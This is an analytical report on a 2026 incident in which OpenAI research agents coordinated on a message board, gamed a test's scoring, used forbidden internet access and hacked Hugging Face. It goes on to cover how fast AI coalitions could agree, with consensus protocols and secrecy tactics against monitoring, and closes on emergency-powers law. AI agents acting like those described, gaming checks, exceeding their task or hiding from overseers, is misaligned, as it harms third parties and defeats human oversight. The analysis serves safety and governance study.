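Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) four days after Coxon's statement. He argued that companies must increase AI's capabilities more slowly. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The other was the attack on Hugging Face, in which, he wrote, a swarm of agents had acted like a fanatically devoted collective. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers.

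Other industry leaders agreed within hours of Amodei's essay, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). The essay appeared at 10:00 in Washington, and Elon Musk endorsed it an hour later. Sam Altman of OpenAI followed at 12:30, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said at 19:00 that the direction was right but the details needed work. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, also signed a petition asking the US government to help pace the automation of AI development.

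Amodei proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access its employees have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and Altman promised similar oversight at OpenAI.

President Donald Trump answered the next day that "very negative forces" were raising fears about things that "won't happen", and said the United States had to stay ahead of China. His government had set up a voluntary security review for new models in August, before these warnings.

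Even so, within three weeks the United States and China agreed, during President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports that they also agreed on a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November. Xi said that AI must develop under human control, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026).

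On 29 September, 17 days after Amodei's essay, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page document that Trump called "morally binding". The accord calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by boards, but refers only vaguely to future laws.

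The hotline and the accord came quickly, but neither required governments to accept the whole warning. A hotline is useful even to people who think a disaster is unlikely, and the accord left companies to police themselves. Neither limited how fast AI may improve, which was Amodei's main request. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei welcomed both and called for legislation that included such limits. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (March 2026) had suggested that rapid progress on global rules might become politically possible only in a crisis.

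### The case for doubting them

Many critics pointed to the companies' interests. David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, the warning was either an attempt to get rules that suited them or an election-season trick. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. But Karpf accepted that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, and mainly objected to letting the industry regulate itself.

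Interests do not explain everything. Coxon left the industry, and Altman said that OpenAI would postpone its own share sale to focus on safety. But OpenAI was reportedly also seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, so the postponement may have cost it less than it seemed.

Earlier warnings about AI also give people a reason to doubt later ones. Amodei still thinks campaigners' 2023 call for a pause made little sense, because the models of that time could not act coherently on their own or deceive people to any significant degree. By his account, people who ignored the campaigners then were right, but he says models have since become capable of both.

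The number of people who raised the alarm is also weaker evidence than it seems. Musk, Altman and Hassabis were all responding to Amodei's essay, which relied heavily on one incident. Like officials who all rely on one intelligence report, the four of them provide much less evidence than four separate discoveries would. Their agreement is still some evidence, because the other three know their own systems and could have said that Amodei was wrong.

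Amodei's forecast about the internet also assumes that AI agents will become much more capable while remaining about as misaligned as those that attacked Hugging Face, which did little economic damage. The forecast fails if companies improve their models' behaviour as quickly as their capabilities. OpenAI's record gives some reason to worry that they won't, since its engineers saw unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its significance until July.

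Some opponents of a slowdown dispute the remedy more than the danger. Sacks and others warned that China would catch up if American companies slowed down, and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, also argued against slowing, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). A person could fully believe Amodei's warning and still agree with them. Amodei himself partly agrees with them. He wrote that democracies can safely slow down only by as much as their lead over China.

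Amodei's forecast of 6 to 12 months at least has a date range, March to September 2027. If no swarm has taken over the internet by then, many people will probably count the forecast as another false alarm, even if the evaluators and the extra safety work prevented a takeover.

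## How fast a group of AI agents could decide and act

Amodei's forecast depends on how quickly a group of AI agents could agree on a plan and carry it out. A thousand agents could in theory agree in under a minute, but in experiments many groups never agree, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face needed days.

### The theoretical minimum

To act together, agents must find one another, exchange proposals, agree on one and carry it out. Finding one another takes no time if a company has already connected the agents as a team, but it may never happen if they run in isolation. How long the plan takes to carry out depends on what it involves. The time needed to exchange proposals and agree on one is easier to estimate because both steps consist mostly of writing and reading messages.

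Suppose 1,000 agents sit at the bottom of a tree with ten branches at every point. They report to 100 coordinators, who report to ten senior coordinators, who report to a single agent at the top. Each message is 300 tokens long (tokens are the words and parts of words that language models read and write). Each agent writes 100 tokens a second, so a message takes 3 seconds. Proposals travel up three levels, with a new summary at each, and the chosen plan travels down three:

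writing time = (3 + 3) × (300 ÷ 100) = 18 seconds

Network delays might bring the total to about 20 seconds. Each tenfold increase in the number of agents would add one level and 6 seconds of writing, so a million agents would need 36 seconds of writing.

The time a group needs depends heavily on how its agents pass messages. If 1,000 agents passed one message along a chain, and each took 3 seconds to rewrite it, they would need 50 minutes. If every agent wrote to all the others at once, the writing would take 3 seconds, but each agent would then have to read about 300,000 tokens.

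The estimate leaves out the long private reasoning that many current models write before they answer. If each agent wrote 6,000 tokens of reasoning before every message, the six steps would take a little over 6 minutes, and three rounds of objections and new proposals would take about 19 minutes. Both are still far shorter than the four days that 32 people needed in the earlier model to sign something nobody disputed.

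The tree is fast because the agent at the top decides alone. In Buchanan and Tullock's terms, it has almost no decision cost, but it offers the other agents no protection against a bad plan. The tree is also fragile, because any one of the ten senior coordinators can mislead the 110 agents below it by failing or lying.

### Agreement protocols

Computer scientists have worked since about 1980 on how a group of machines can agree when some of them are faulty. The hardest case is a "Byzantine" fault, in which a machine may do anything, including sending conflicting messages to different members. A group can guarantee agreement despite f such faults only if it has at least 3f + 1 members. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) applies this classic rule to AI agents.

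Three members therefore cannot cope with one traitor. Suppose B tells A to attack, but C tells A that B's order was to wait. Either B gave two different orders or C is lying, and A cannot tell which. If a fourth member, D, also received B's order, A can compare three accounts and follow the majority. If B is honest, at most one account is false, so the majority is correct. If B is the traitor, A, C and D are all honest, so they have the same three accounts and make the same choice.

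The same reasoning works for larger groups. In a group of 3f + 1 members, f of which may be faulty, an agent can count on only 2f + 1 answers, because the faulty members may never reply. Any two sets of 2f + 1 members share at least f + 1 members, and at least one must be honest. An honest member won't confirm two contradictory plans, so the group cannot adopt both.

By this rule, 1,000 agents can tolerate 333 traitors, since 3 × 333 + 1 = 1,000, but tolerating more traitors takes more time. A protocol that guarantees exact agreement despite f traitors needs at least f + 1 rounds of messages in the worst case. For 333 traitors, that is 334 rounds, or about 17 minutes of writing at 3 seconds a round. Agents that prepared for only ten traitors would need 11 rounds, or 33 seconds.

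The rule has exceptions. A group may need fewer honest members if messages are digitally signed and arrive within a known time, or if faulty machines do nothing worse than stop working. Protocols that use random choices usually finish in far fewer rounds than the worst case.

These protocols also assume that members know who belongs to the group. If anyone can join under many names, a single saboteur can pose as several hundred members. In principle, people could disrupt an AI coalition by adding their own agents or altering some of its members. They would need to control more than a third of the group to remove the guarantee of agreement, and even then the coalition might agree.

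### Whether language models agree in experiments

Agents can run an agreement protocol as ordinary software, but most experiments let language models exchange messages until they agree, which works much less well.

In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents to settle on a whole number between 0 and 50. Although the agents had no reason to prefer one number over another, only 41.6 per cent of 600 groups without saboteurs agreed on a valid number, meaning one that a member had started with. Groups of 4 succeeded 46.6 per cent of the time and groups of 16 succeeded 33.3 per cent of the time. Most of the groups that failed ran out of time after 50 rounds.

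Warning the agents that saboteurs might be present also slowed them down, even when there were none. When Berdoz and colleagues removed the warning, agents using the larger of the two models tested succeeded 75 per cent of the time instead of 59, and they agreed in half the time.

Anand and Pappas ran a similar game with 15 honest agents and a growing number of saboteurs. The agents often failed to agree even when the 3f + 1 rule meant that agreement was possible, and extra rounds did not reliably help. When the researchers added a simple filter that removed the highest and lowest few proposals before each agent saw them, nearly every group agreed.

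The saboteurs in that experiment were easy to filter out because they always proposed extreme numbers. A cleverer saboteur might have got past the filter. Still, the result suggests that experiments with unaided models underestimate what a prepared coalition could do, because its members could write such a filter themselves.

#### Larger groups

More capable models can agree in much larger groups. *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024) reports an experiment in which each agent began with one of two meaningless opinions. One agent at a time then saw everyone else's opinion and chose again. In groups of 50, agents running GPT-4 Turbo or Claude 3 Opus reached agreement in all 20 trials, while agents running two weaker models never did.

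De Marzo and colleagues found that a single formula describes nearly all the models. If m is the share of agents with the first opinion minus the share with the second, the probability that an agent chooses the first is

P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1]

where β measures how strongly the model follows the majority. Suppose the group is split 60 to 40, so that m = 0.2. An agent with β = 1 joins the majority about 60 per cent of the time, whereas one with β = 3.75 joins it about 82 per cent of the time.

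For a group of N agents, β has a threshold at roughly half the natural logarithm of N, or about 3.5 for 1,000 agents. Above this threshold, the time to agree grows only with the logarithm of N, so a group twenty times as large needs less than twice as long. Below it, the time grows exponentially, and large groups effectively never agree.

Most models follow the majority less strongly in bigger groups, so each has a critical group size beyond which agreement becomes very unlikely. The critical size was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not reached its limit at 1,000, the largest group tested. De Marzo and colleagues put the limit for informal human groups at about 200. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and the critical size rose with a model's general ability, so current models can probably manage larger groups.

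The reason for the limit is unclear. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) attributes it to perception. Agents recognise a clear majority in a list of any length, but they miss a slight one in a long list. If so, a short program that counted the votes for them would remove the limit. But De Marzo and colleagues found that the models did about equally well at simple counting whatever the length of the list, which suggests that something about the social setting matters too.

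#### Agents with conflicting preferences

Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann (2026), in *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives*, gave 36 agents a reason to disagree about whether to choose red or blue. If all of them chose the same colour within 50 rounds, the agents who preferred that colour earned 20 pence and the others earned 15. Otherwise, nobody earned anything.

In one experiment, AI agents in a network had to agree on a single colour. Agents running on six older open models succeeded in only 7.6 per cent of 2,160 games, while people in similar experiments succeeded between 18 and 95 per cent of the time. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two OpenAI models involved in the attack on Hugging Face, succeeded in 72 per cent of 180 games. They gave up their own colour more readily than the older models' agents did, and they told their neighbours what was happening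 elsewhere in the network.

The shape of the network also mattered. Groups of GPT-5.6 Sol agents that could send messages to their neighbours agreed in all 30 games when a few agents had many connections. When the agents were in nine tight clusters with few links between them, they agreed in 18 of 30 games with messages and in none without them. An agent in such a cluster sees that most of its neighbours share its colour, so it has no reason to change, even if the next cluster has settled on the other colour. Groups that had not agreed by round 30 were mostly stuck.

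These experiments measure time in rounds. If a round takes a minute, including reasoning, 30 rounds take half an hour. That is far longer than the theoretical minimum but much less time than most of the institutions described earlier need.

#### Working together after agreeing

Agents also lose time when they work together. *Silo-Bench* (2026) compares groups whose members each hold part of the information with a single agent that holds all of it. It reports that pairs lost between 15 and 49 per cent of the single agent's success rate, and that groups of 50 lost between 80 and 100 per cent on the harder tasks. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), doubling a group from 10 agents to 20 cut the efficiency of GPT-5-mini from 95 to 30 per cent. Total output generally still rose for the more competent models, but by much less than the number of agents.

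Agents can also block each other. *DPBench* (2026) tests agents that need the same resources. When they all act at once, each may take one resource and wait forever for another. Four of the six models tested avoided this when the agents took turns, which is safer but slower. Several rounds of discussion before acting also helped.

A hierarchy like the tree in the first example does not solve these problems by itself. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classifies 1,702 records of failed coordination. In 1,379 of them (81 per cent), a moderator or another part of the hierarchy chose badly, left a conflict unresolved or made an error worse.

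Some of these losses may be easy to fix. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) finds that pairs of agents do worse than one agent with all the information, partly because they fail to ask for what they need or to use what they are told. Simple changes to the agents' instructions reduced the problem. A coalition of agents trained together might already have learned to avoid such mistakes.

### Two clocks in July 2026

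The agents that attacked Hugging Face were supposed to be working separately on a cybersecurity test. Two staff members of the research organisation METR and one from Redwood Research reconstructed the agents' side of the attack from about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' own messages (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

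#### The agents' clock

The agents' main message board started at about 23:00 UTC on 8 July, when one agent with an apparently impossible task asked others for help. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted more than 1,000 messages, and within four hours, according to Greenblatt (2026), the group had found a way to cheat on every task in the test.

About ten hours after the board started, a second agent arrived with the same task and a much larger budget. The first agent handed over its notes, and the second began assigning work to other agents, who passed some of it on. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with the second agent.

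The agents attacked Hugging Face without voting on it. On 9 July one of them suggested looking there for useful information, and at about 04:40 on 11 July another found a way to read data on the company's servers. The share of active agents taking part then rose from about 20 per cent to more than 90 per cent within hours. Like Silicon Valley Bank's depositors, each could act alone as soon as it heard the news. By early on 12 July, just over three days after the first message on the board, the agents had extensive control over parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure.

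About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never used the board.

#### The company's clock

According to OpenAI's own technical report, agents first left one another notes in May, during training. By about 26 May, an internal team had seen some of this activity, along with forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board and advised that there was no need to stop the test.

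| Date in 2026 | Agents | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| May | Leave one another notes during training | A team notices notes and forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Take control of an internal software service | Staff investigate an alert and let the test continue |
| 4–7 July | Overload the service until it fails | Staff take it offline, make repairs and resume testing |
| 8–9 July | Start a new message board; 53 join in three hours | No response recorded |
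| 11–13 July | About 700 join the attack on Hugging Face | No response recorded |
| 16–17 July | Some remain active in OpenAI's systems | Asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data is affected |
| 19–20 July | Gain further control of OpenAI's systems | Investigates an alert, identifies its own agents and stops the test |
| 23–29 July | | Shuts down the research models involved |

OpenAI took 23 days to identify its own agents, counting from the alert of 27 June, or 55 days counting from 26 May. The June date is probably the fairer starting point, because OpenAI found no evidence that the agents' use of Hugging Face in May was part of the July attack. The May activity was still relevant, because OpenAI had trained the July agents during the period when agents were using a message board.

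Most of the delay came before the OpenAI leaders responsible for responding to incidents recognized the problem. Two weeks before the alert of 19 July, other staff had seen the message board, but these leaders had not known about it or understood why it mattered. After the alert, OpenAI needed only about a day to connect its agents to the attack and begin containing them. Shutting everything down took longer. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had stopped all work with the family of models involved, but it found and stopped one more version on 29 July.

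Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July, a week before OpenAI identified them. It didn't need to know that AI agents were responsible, because it could treat the attack as an ordinary break-in. It was also lucky that most of the agents had already stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July, probably because an unrelated process ended their runs.

The timing of the agents' actions is less certain than these dates suggest. Wijk and colleagues had to reconstruct many of the times, and they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts. They warn that the model made mistakes and may have made the coordination look more impressive than it was. This is also a single incident, although Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* notes that Anthropic and Meta later said their models had also hacked real systems during testing.

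The agents needed just over three days to find one another, organise and take control of another company's systems. Even with the doubts above, few of the institutional decisions in the earlier tables were faster. But the agents took thousands of times longer than the 20-second minimum, and what slowed them may also slow a more dangerous coalition.

### Whether AI systems would unite

Wei Dai argues that AI systems could coordinate much more easily than people. In Dai's view, most of the difficulty of coordinating in practice comes from differences in values, which AI systems with the same values would avoid. Developers can also create a far wider range of minds than evolution has, and some of these will probably be much better at coordinating than people are. Since coordinating well is a competitive advantage, developers have a reason to look for such minds.

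Others have added that AI systems could show one another their code, describe their preferences exactly and predict one another's behaviour, whereas people have to rely on promises that others may not believe.

Critics reply that a group can share the same values and still coordinate badly, as the experiments with numbers show. They also doubt that AI systems can prove what their goals are. A language model's goals depend on billions of numerical settings rather than being written in its code. Nobody can yet read those settings reliably, and the model itself may be no better at it. An AI could also mislead others by choosing what to reveal.

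On this view, AI systems would not act as a unified group unless something made them. Models from competing companies may have different goals, and so may copies of one model that work for different users. A weaker system might also expect a stronger one to ignore its interests once people had lost control, in which case it would do better to report the plan to people than to join it.

The July incident partly supports both sides. The agents united without proving anything to one another, and more than 90 per cent of those active on the board joined the attack. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, but only a few considered alerting people and none did. At least one refused to take part.

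They also had unusually strong reasons to cooperate. About 95 per cent were copies of one research model, which OpenAI had trained to persist and to work with other agents. They were taking the same test, and many had impossible tasks. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board were among the hardest 22 per cent. In an analysis of 100 agents' reasoning for Wijk and colleagues, 97 agents wanted to learn how the test's scoring program worked and 21 mentioned helping other agents.

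The incident therefore shows that copies with the same problem can unite within hours. It provides little evidence about copies with opposing tasks or models from different companies. GPT-5.6 Sol, which made up the other 5 per cent, also joined in, but it came from the same company and was taking the same test.

#### Promises that nobody can check

Agents that cannot verify promises need time to settle disputes. In July, one agent agreed to an experiment that would probably ruin its task, then tried to postpone it by two hours. It went ahead only after another agent urged it to keep its promise.

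The agents also had trouble knowing who had written a message, because anyone could post under any name. On 13 July, more than four days after the board started, one agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another and set off an unwanted action. At least 19 agents then began signing their messages cryptographically by the end of that day, although one apparently acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

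A digital signature proves who sent a message, but not that the sender will keep its promises. The more a plan depends on promises, the more the agents must either trust one another or take time to check. Copies of the same model may trust one another more readily, which would let them act faster but leave them open to an impostor.

#### Secrecy

A coalition that wants to stay hidden has to communicate less. If each agent in the tree could send only one message an hour without attracting attention, the six steps would take six hours instead of 20 seconds. At one message a day, they would take six days.

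The July agents paid little attention to this. They tried to deceive the scoring program and get past automated security checks, but Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs that the agents were trying to hide from people. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI's staff could have read. On 4 July an earlier group had overloaded the service it was using, and the resulting failure led to an investigation the next day.

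A more careful coalition would be slower but harder to detect, so secrecy may not give people more time to respond.

#### Duplicated work

In July, the coordinating agent complained that too many agents were doing the same work. The agents developed rules to prevent this, such as naming an owner for each shared resource and announcing a "hold" when others should leave it alone. The rules often worked, but some agents ignored holds, and at least once an agent found that another had overwritten its work. One agent proposed a risky action, gave the others only about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when none did.

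Useful ideas could also spread slowly. One agent created a mailbox for its messages on 9 July, but nobody used it. Another agent independently invented the same thing about five hours later, and the idea took many more hours to spread.

A coalition might have to learn these lessons only once, because shutting down its members does not remove what they have learned if their notes remain. Agents that arrived after 13 July found the old board and adopted its system of signatures. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model regained control of an internal service by using material that earlier agents had left behind.

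### Experiments and physical steps

Some parts of a plan take time however quickly the agents think. The July agents wanted to know how the scoring program worked, but it ran only after an agent submitted its answer, and submitting ended that agent's run. So they had to recruit agents willing to finish early and send back information automatically. They began on 9 July and learned part of how the program worked early on 11 July.

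Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, uses a simulation to show how such tests limit progress. An agent improves its abilities by testing hypotheses, a fraction r of which are useful. It identifies a useful one by judgement with probability β and otherwise picks at random, so that

probability of a useful test = β + (1 − β)r

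Intelligence affects which hypothesis the agent tests, but not how long the test takes. If one hypothesis in ten is useful, an agent with β = 0.9 picks a useful one 91 per cent of the time, and an agent with β = 0.1 does so 19 per cent of the time, so the first is about 4.8 times as fast. Its advantage grows as useful hypotheses become rarer, but it cannot exceed ninefold (0.9 ÷ 0.1).

Slow tests delay even an agent that always chooses perfectly. In Luuk's simulation, such an agent needed 9.4 units of time when each test took one unit, as it might in software, and 902 when each took 100, as it might in a laboratory. Compulsory approvals had a similar effect. When some steps in the digital setting required a long wait for permission, the advantage of the agent with β = 0.9 over the one with β = 0.1 fell from 8.6-fold to 2.8-fold.

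The ninefold limit follows from how Luuk defines intelligence, so it isn't a prediction about real systems. The simulated agent also chooses one test at a time, whereas a coalition could run thousands at once. But a week-long cell culture would still take a week, however many laboratories the coalition used. A coalition that needed new machines, biological materials or large amounts of electricity would also depend on deliveries and on people, who might notice and refuse.

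These limits offer little protection against an attack carried out entirely on computers. According to OpenAI, the agents gained extensive control across several groups of machines less than 13 hours after they first ran their own commands on a single Hugging Face machine. Luuk accepts that digital settings weaken the argument and recommends requiring physical steps before AI systems can take dangerous actions. Stock exchanges similarly use automatic halts to give people time to catch up with trading software.

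### Fast agreement and shared errors

Copies of one model can agree quickly partly because they make the same mistakes. The July agents had a way to produce the right answer to every task within hours. They did not submit those answers, because they believed the scoring program would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had cheated. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to get around this check, but OpenAI was not using one, and the agents could have had perfect scores on the first day.

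People's errors are usually more independent, like those of Condorcet's voters, so a human group would probably have included someone who doubted the assumption and tried submitting an answer. In AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, De Marzo warns that well-coordinated agents can agree completely and still be wrong.

Larger groups may also settle on a shared bias more reliably. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) describes groups of agents that have to agree on one of two words. In small groups, chance can decide which word is chosen. Above a certain size, all groups running the same model choose the same word in about the same time.

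People may be able to exploit this, since false information that fools one copy will probably fool most of the others. But it also makes a coalition of copies harder to deter, because a group that doesn't question its own assumptions may attack when it has nothing to gain. For example, the July agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how to defeat a check that OpenAI was not running.

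## Emergency powers

Few institutions could match the speed of the July agents under their normal procedures, but most countries let officials skip some of those procedures in an emergency.

An emergency power usually begins with a declaration, which allows measures that would otherwise be illegal or need somebody's consent, such as searching homes without a warrant, banning gatherings or seizing property. The law also has to settle who may declare an emergency, who can end it, and when it lapses if nobody acts. In Buchanan and Tullock's terms, a declaration lowers decision cost, because often only one person has to consent, but it raises external cost, the harm this person can do to others. Time limits and votes are meant to limit that harm.

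### Four designs

In the Roman Republic, a dictator was an emergency official who had to step down when the task was done, and after six months at the latest. One of the two consuls, the chief magistrates, named the dictator, usually at the Senate's request, and by custom did not name himself. The dictator could give orders even to the consuls. According to the historian Livy, Cincinnatus rescued a trapped army in 458 BC and resigned on the sixteenth day. Rome appointed dictators dozens of times over three centuries before the office fell out of use around 200 BC. Sulla revived it in 82 BC without the six-month limit, and Julius Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC.

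Article 48 of Germany's 1919 Weimar constitution gave the president emergency powers with no time limit. If public order was seriously endangered, he could use the army and suspend basic rights, including free speech and protection from arrest. The Reichstag, the parliament, could cancel these measures by majority vote, but another article let the president dissolve the Reichstag. In July 1930 President Paul von Hindenburg issued a budget by emergency decree, and when the Reichstag voted to cancel it, he dissolved the Reichstag and reissued the decree. By 1932 the Reichstag was passing about five laws a year while the president issued around 60 decrees. After the Reichstag building burned in February 1933, Hindenburg suspended civil liberties within a day at Adolf Hitler's request, and they remained suspended until 1945.

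Under a 1955 law, a state of emergency in France lapses after 12 days unless parliament passes a law to extend it. The cabinet declared one on the night of the Paris attacks of 13 November 2015, which allowed the police to search homes and put people under house arrest without first asking a judge. Parliament extended it within a week, by 551 votes to 6 in the National Assembly, and then five more times, so it lasted almost two years. Just before it ended, parliament wrote several of the powers into ordinary law.

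In the United States, the National Emergencies Act of 1976 lets the president declare an emergency alone, which gives access to more than a hundred powers in other laws. The emergency lapses after a year, but the president can renew it without asking Congress. Forty-five years after Jimmy Carter declared an emergency over Iran in 1979, presidents were still renewing it. Congress could originally end an emergency by a vote that the president could not veto. The Supreme Court ruled out such votes in 1983, so Congress now needs two-thirds of both chambers to end an emergency if the president vetoes its resolution. In 2019 both chambers voted to end Donald Trump's emergency on the Mexican border. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House fell 38 votes short of overriding the veto.

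| Design | Who declares | Who can end it early | When it lapses if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roman dictatorship | A consul, who names someone else | The dictator, by resigning | Six months at most |
| Weimar, Article 48 | The president | The president or a majority of the Reichstag | Never |
| French state of emergency | The cabinet | The government or parliament | 12 days |
| US National Emergencies Act | The president | The president, or Congress if it can overcome a veto | One year |

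All four let somebody act on the first day, so they are about equally fast. They differ more in what happens when a legislature is divided, frightened or busy. A French emergency ends unless parliament votes to extend it, while an American one continues until the president lets it lapse or Congress votes by a very large majority to end it.

### Whether law can limit an emergency

The German jurist Carl Schmitt, who joined the Nazi party in 1933, thought legal limits on emergency powers were largely an illusion. His *Political Theology* (1922) opens with the sentence "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception." He argued that a constitution can name who acts in an emergency but cannot describe in advance when an emergency exists or what it will require. In his view, whoever decides those things is therefore above the law in practice.

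A law can set a deadline for emergency powers without describing the danger, even though Schmitt was right that nobody can list every emergency beforehand. Under the French law, an emergency ends after 12 days, whatever kind of attack prompted it. Schmitt could correctly object that a deadline binds a leader only if soldiers and officials would refuse to obey once it had passed. South Korea's martial law failed in 2024 partly because soldiers and police carried out their orders so passively. But a clear deadline makes it easier for soldiers and officials to know when to refuse.

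The political theorists John Ferejohn and Pasquale Pasquino defend a version of the Roman model in *The Law of the Exception* (2004). The Roman model aimed to restore the normal constitution without changing it, and the people who decided that there was an emergency did not receive the power. They also note that established democracies have rarely used the emergency articles in their constitutions since the Second World War. Governments usually ask parliament for an ordinary law granting temporary special powers, as Britain's did in March 2020. This keeps parliament and the courts involved, but it takes days instead of hours, and a temporary law can easily become permanent.

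Bruce Ackerman, an American constitutional lawyer, tried to prevent that in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), written with terrorist attacks in mind. The president could act alone for a week or two. The emergency would then continue only if a majority of Congress agreed, and would need a larger majority every two months. In a chamber of 435 members who all vote, the rule would work like this:

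| Time since declaration | Share needed to continue | Votes needed | Members who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 weeks | Majority | 218 | 218 |
| About 2 months later | 60 per cent | 261 | 175 |
| About 4 months later | 70 per cent | 305 | 131 |
| About 6 months later, and every 2 months after that | 80 per cent | 348 | 88 |

After half a year, about a fifth of the members could restore normal government. The rule does not slow the response in the first days, when speed matters most.

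Ackerman's rule is a weaker check when almost everyone is frightened. A few days after a lorry driver killed 86 people in Nice in July 2016, French deputies extended the emergency again by 489 votes to 26, a 95 per cent majority that would have satisfied the rule. In a long emergency, the rule could also end powers that are still needed. If copies of a dangerous AI model were still turning up on hijacked computers after eight months, 88 members could end the powers used to remove them, or demand favours in return for keeping those powers. Buchanan and Tullock described this holdout problem, and Ackerman's rule makes it worse by raising the required majority every two months.

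Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, also American law professors, think legislators and judges should mostly defer to the executive in an emergency. In *Terror in the Balance* (2007) they argue that only the executive has the necessary information, secrecy and speed. They accept that governments overreact and make mistakes, but they doubt that judges, who know less and work more slowly, would make fewer. In *The Executive Unbound* (2010) they add that laws like the National Emergencies Act barely restrain presidents, and that elections and public opinion restrain them far more.

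The record of the National Emergencies Act supports them on the last point, but the case for deference is weaker. In 1942 the American government began removing about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them citizens, from their homes on the West Coast. The Supreme Court upheld the removal in 1944. The Justice Department admitted in 2011 that government lawyers had known of intelligence reports that undermined the army's case and had not told the court. Judges who defer to the executive's information can't discover that it is incomplete. Public opinion gave little protection either, because most voters were not among the people removed.

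The disagreement is partly about which mistakes are worse. Posner and Vermeule worry most about the harm done while a court or parliament is still deliberating, while Ackerman worries most about emergency powers that outlast the danger. Ackerman's proposal allows immediate action and requires consent afterward, so the argument about speed is weaker against it than against a rule that requires consent beforehand.

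### What the cross-country studies found

About nine in ten constitutions have emergency provisions. In *Emergencies: on the misuse of government powers* (2022), the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt examined whether emergency powers save lives. They scored how easily each constitution lets a government declare an emergency and how much power the government then gets. They compared these scores with deaths in natural disasters, controlling for each disaster's severity.

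Bjørnskov and Voigt found that disasters killed more people in countries whose constitutions gave the executive more power. They had not expected this, and thought the most plausible explanation was that governments use disasters as a pretext for increasing their own power. Basic rights also suffered more after disasters in countries where an emergency was easy to declare.

Natural disasters are useful for such a comparison because governments don't decide when they happen. But constitutions aren't randomly assigned. Countries that give their leaders sweeping powers may also have weaker building codes, poorer hospitals or more corrupt officials, and researchers can only control for the differences they measure. Many earthquake victims also die within minutes, before any government could declare an emergency. The result is therefore much better evidence that strong emergency powers don't reliably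 save lives than that they cause deaths.

*Autocratization by Decree* (2021), by Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney, follows 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and finds that they were 75 per cent more likely to become less democratic under a state of emergency. This increase is relative. If the risk in a normal year were 4 per cent, for example, it would be 7 per cent in an emergency, and most emergencies would still pass without lasting damage.

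In this study, the effect of the declaration is hard to separate from the effect of whatever led to it. A war or an insurgency can cause both a state of emergency and a decline in democracy. A president who already plans to weaken the courts may declare an emergency as the first step, and would have found another way without it. Lührmann and Rooney show that emergencies are a warning sign and plausibly explain how one can do harm, but the 75 per cent figure is not an estimate of how much harm the law itself does.

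Neither study measured response times, so they don't show how many hours an emergency power saves. Both also concern general powers that may include censorship and detention. A power to switch off certain AI systems is much less useful to a would-be autocrat, although a president could still use it to punish a company.

### Which stages get shorter

Emergency powers mainly shorten the decision stage. They can save a lot of time when many veto players would otherwise have to agree, as the difference in speed between France and the UN in Mali suggests.

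Emergency powers do little to speed up acceptance of a warning, because someone still has to believe it before using them. Margaret Chan could declare an emergency over Ebola without anyone's permission, but she still took 138 days to do it. Giving the power to one person may even slow acceptance, since that person's doubts can then hold up the decision.

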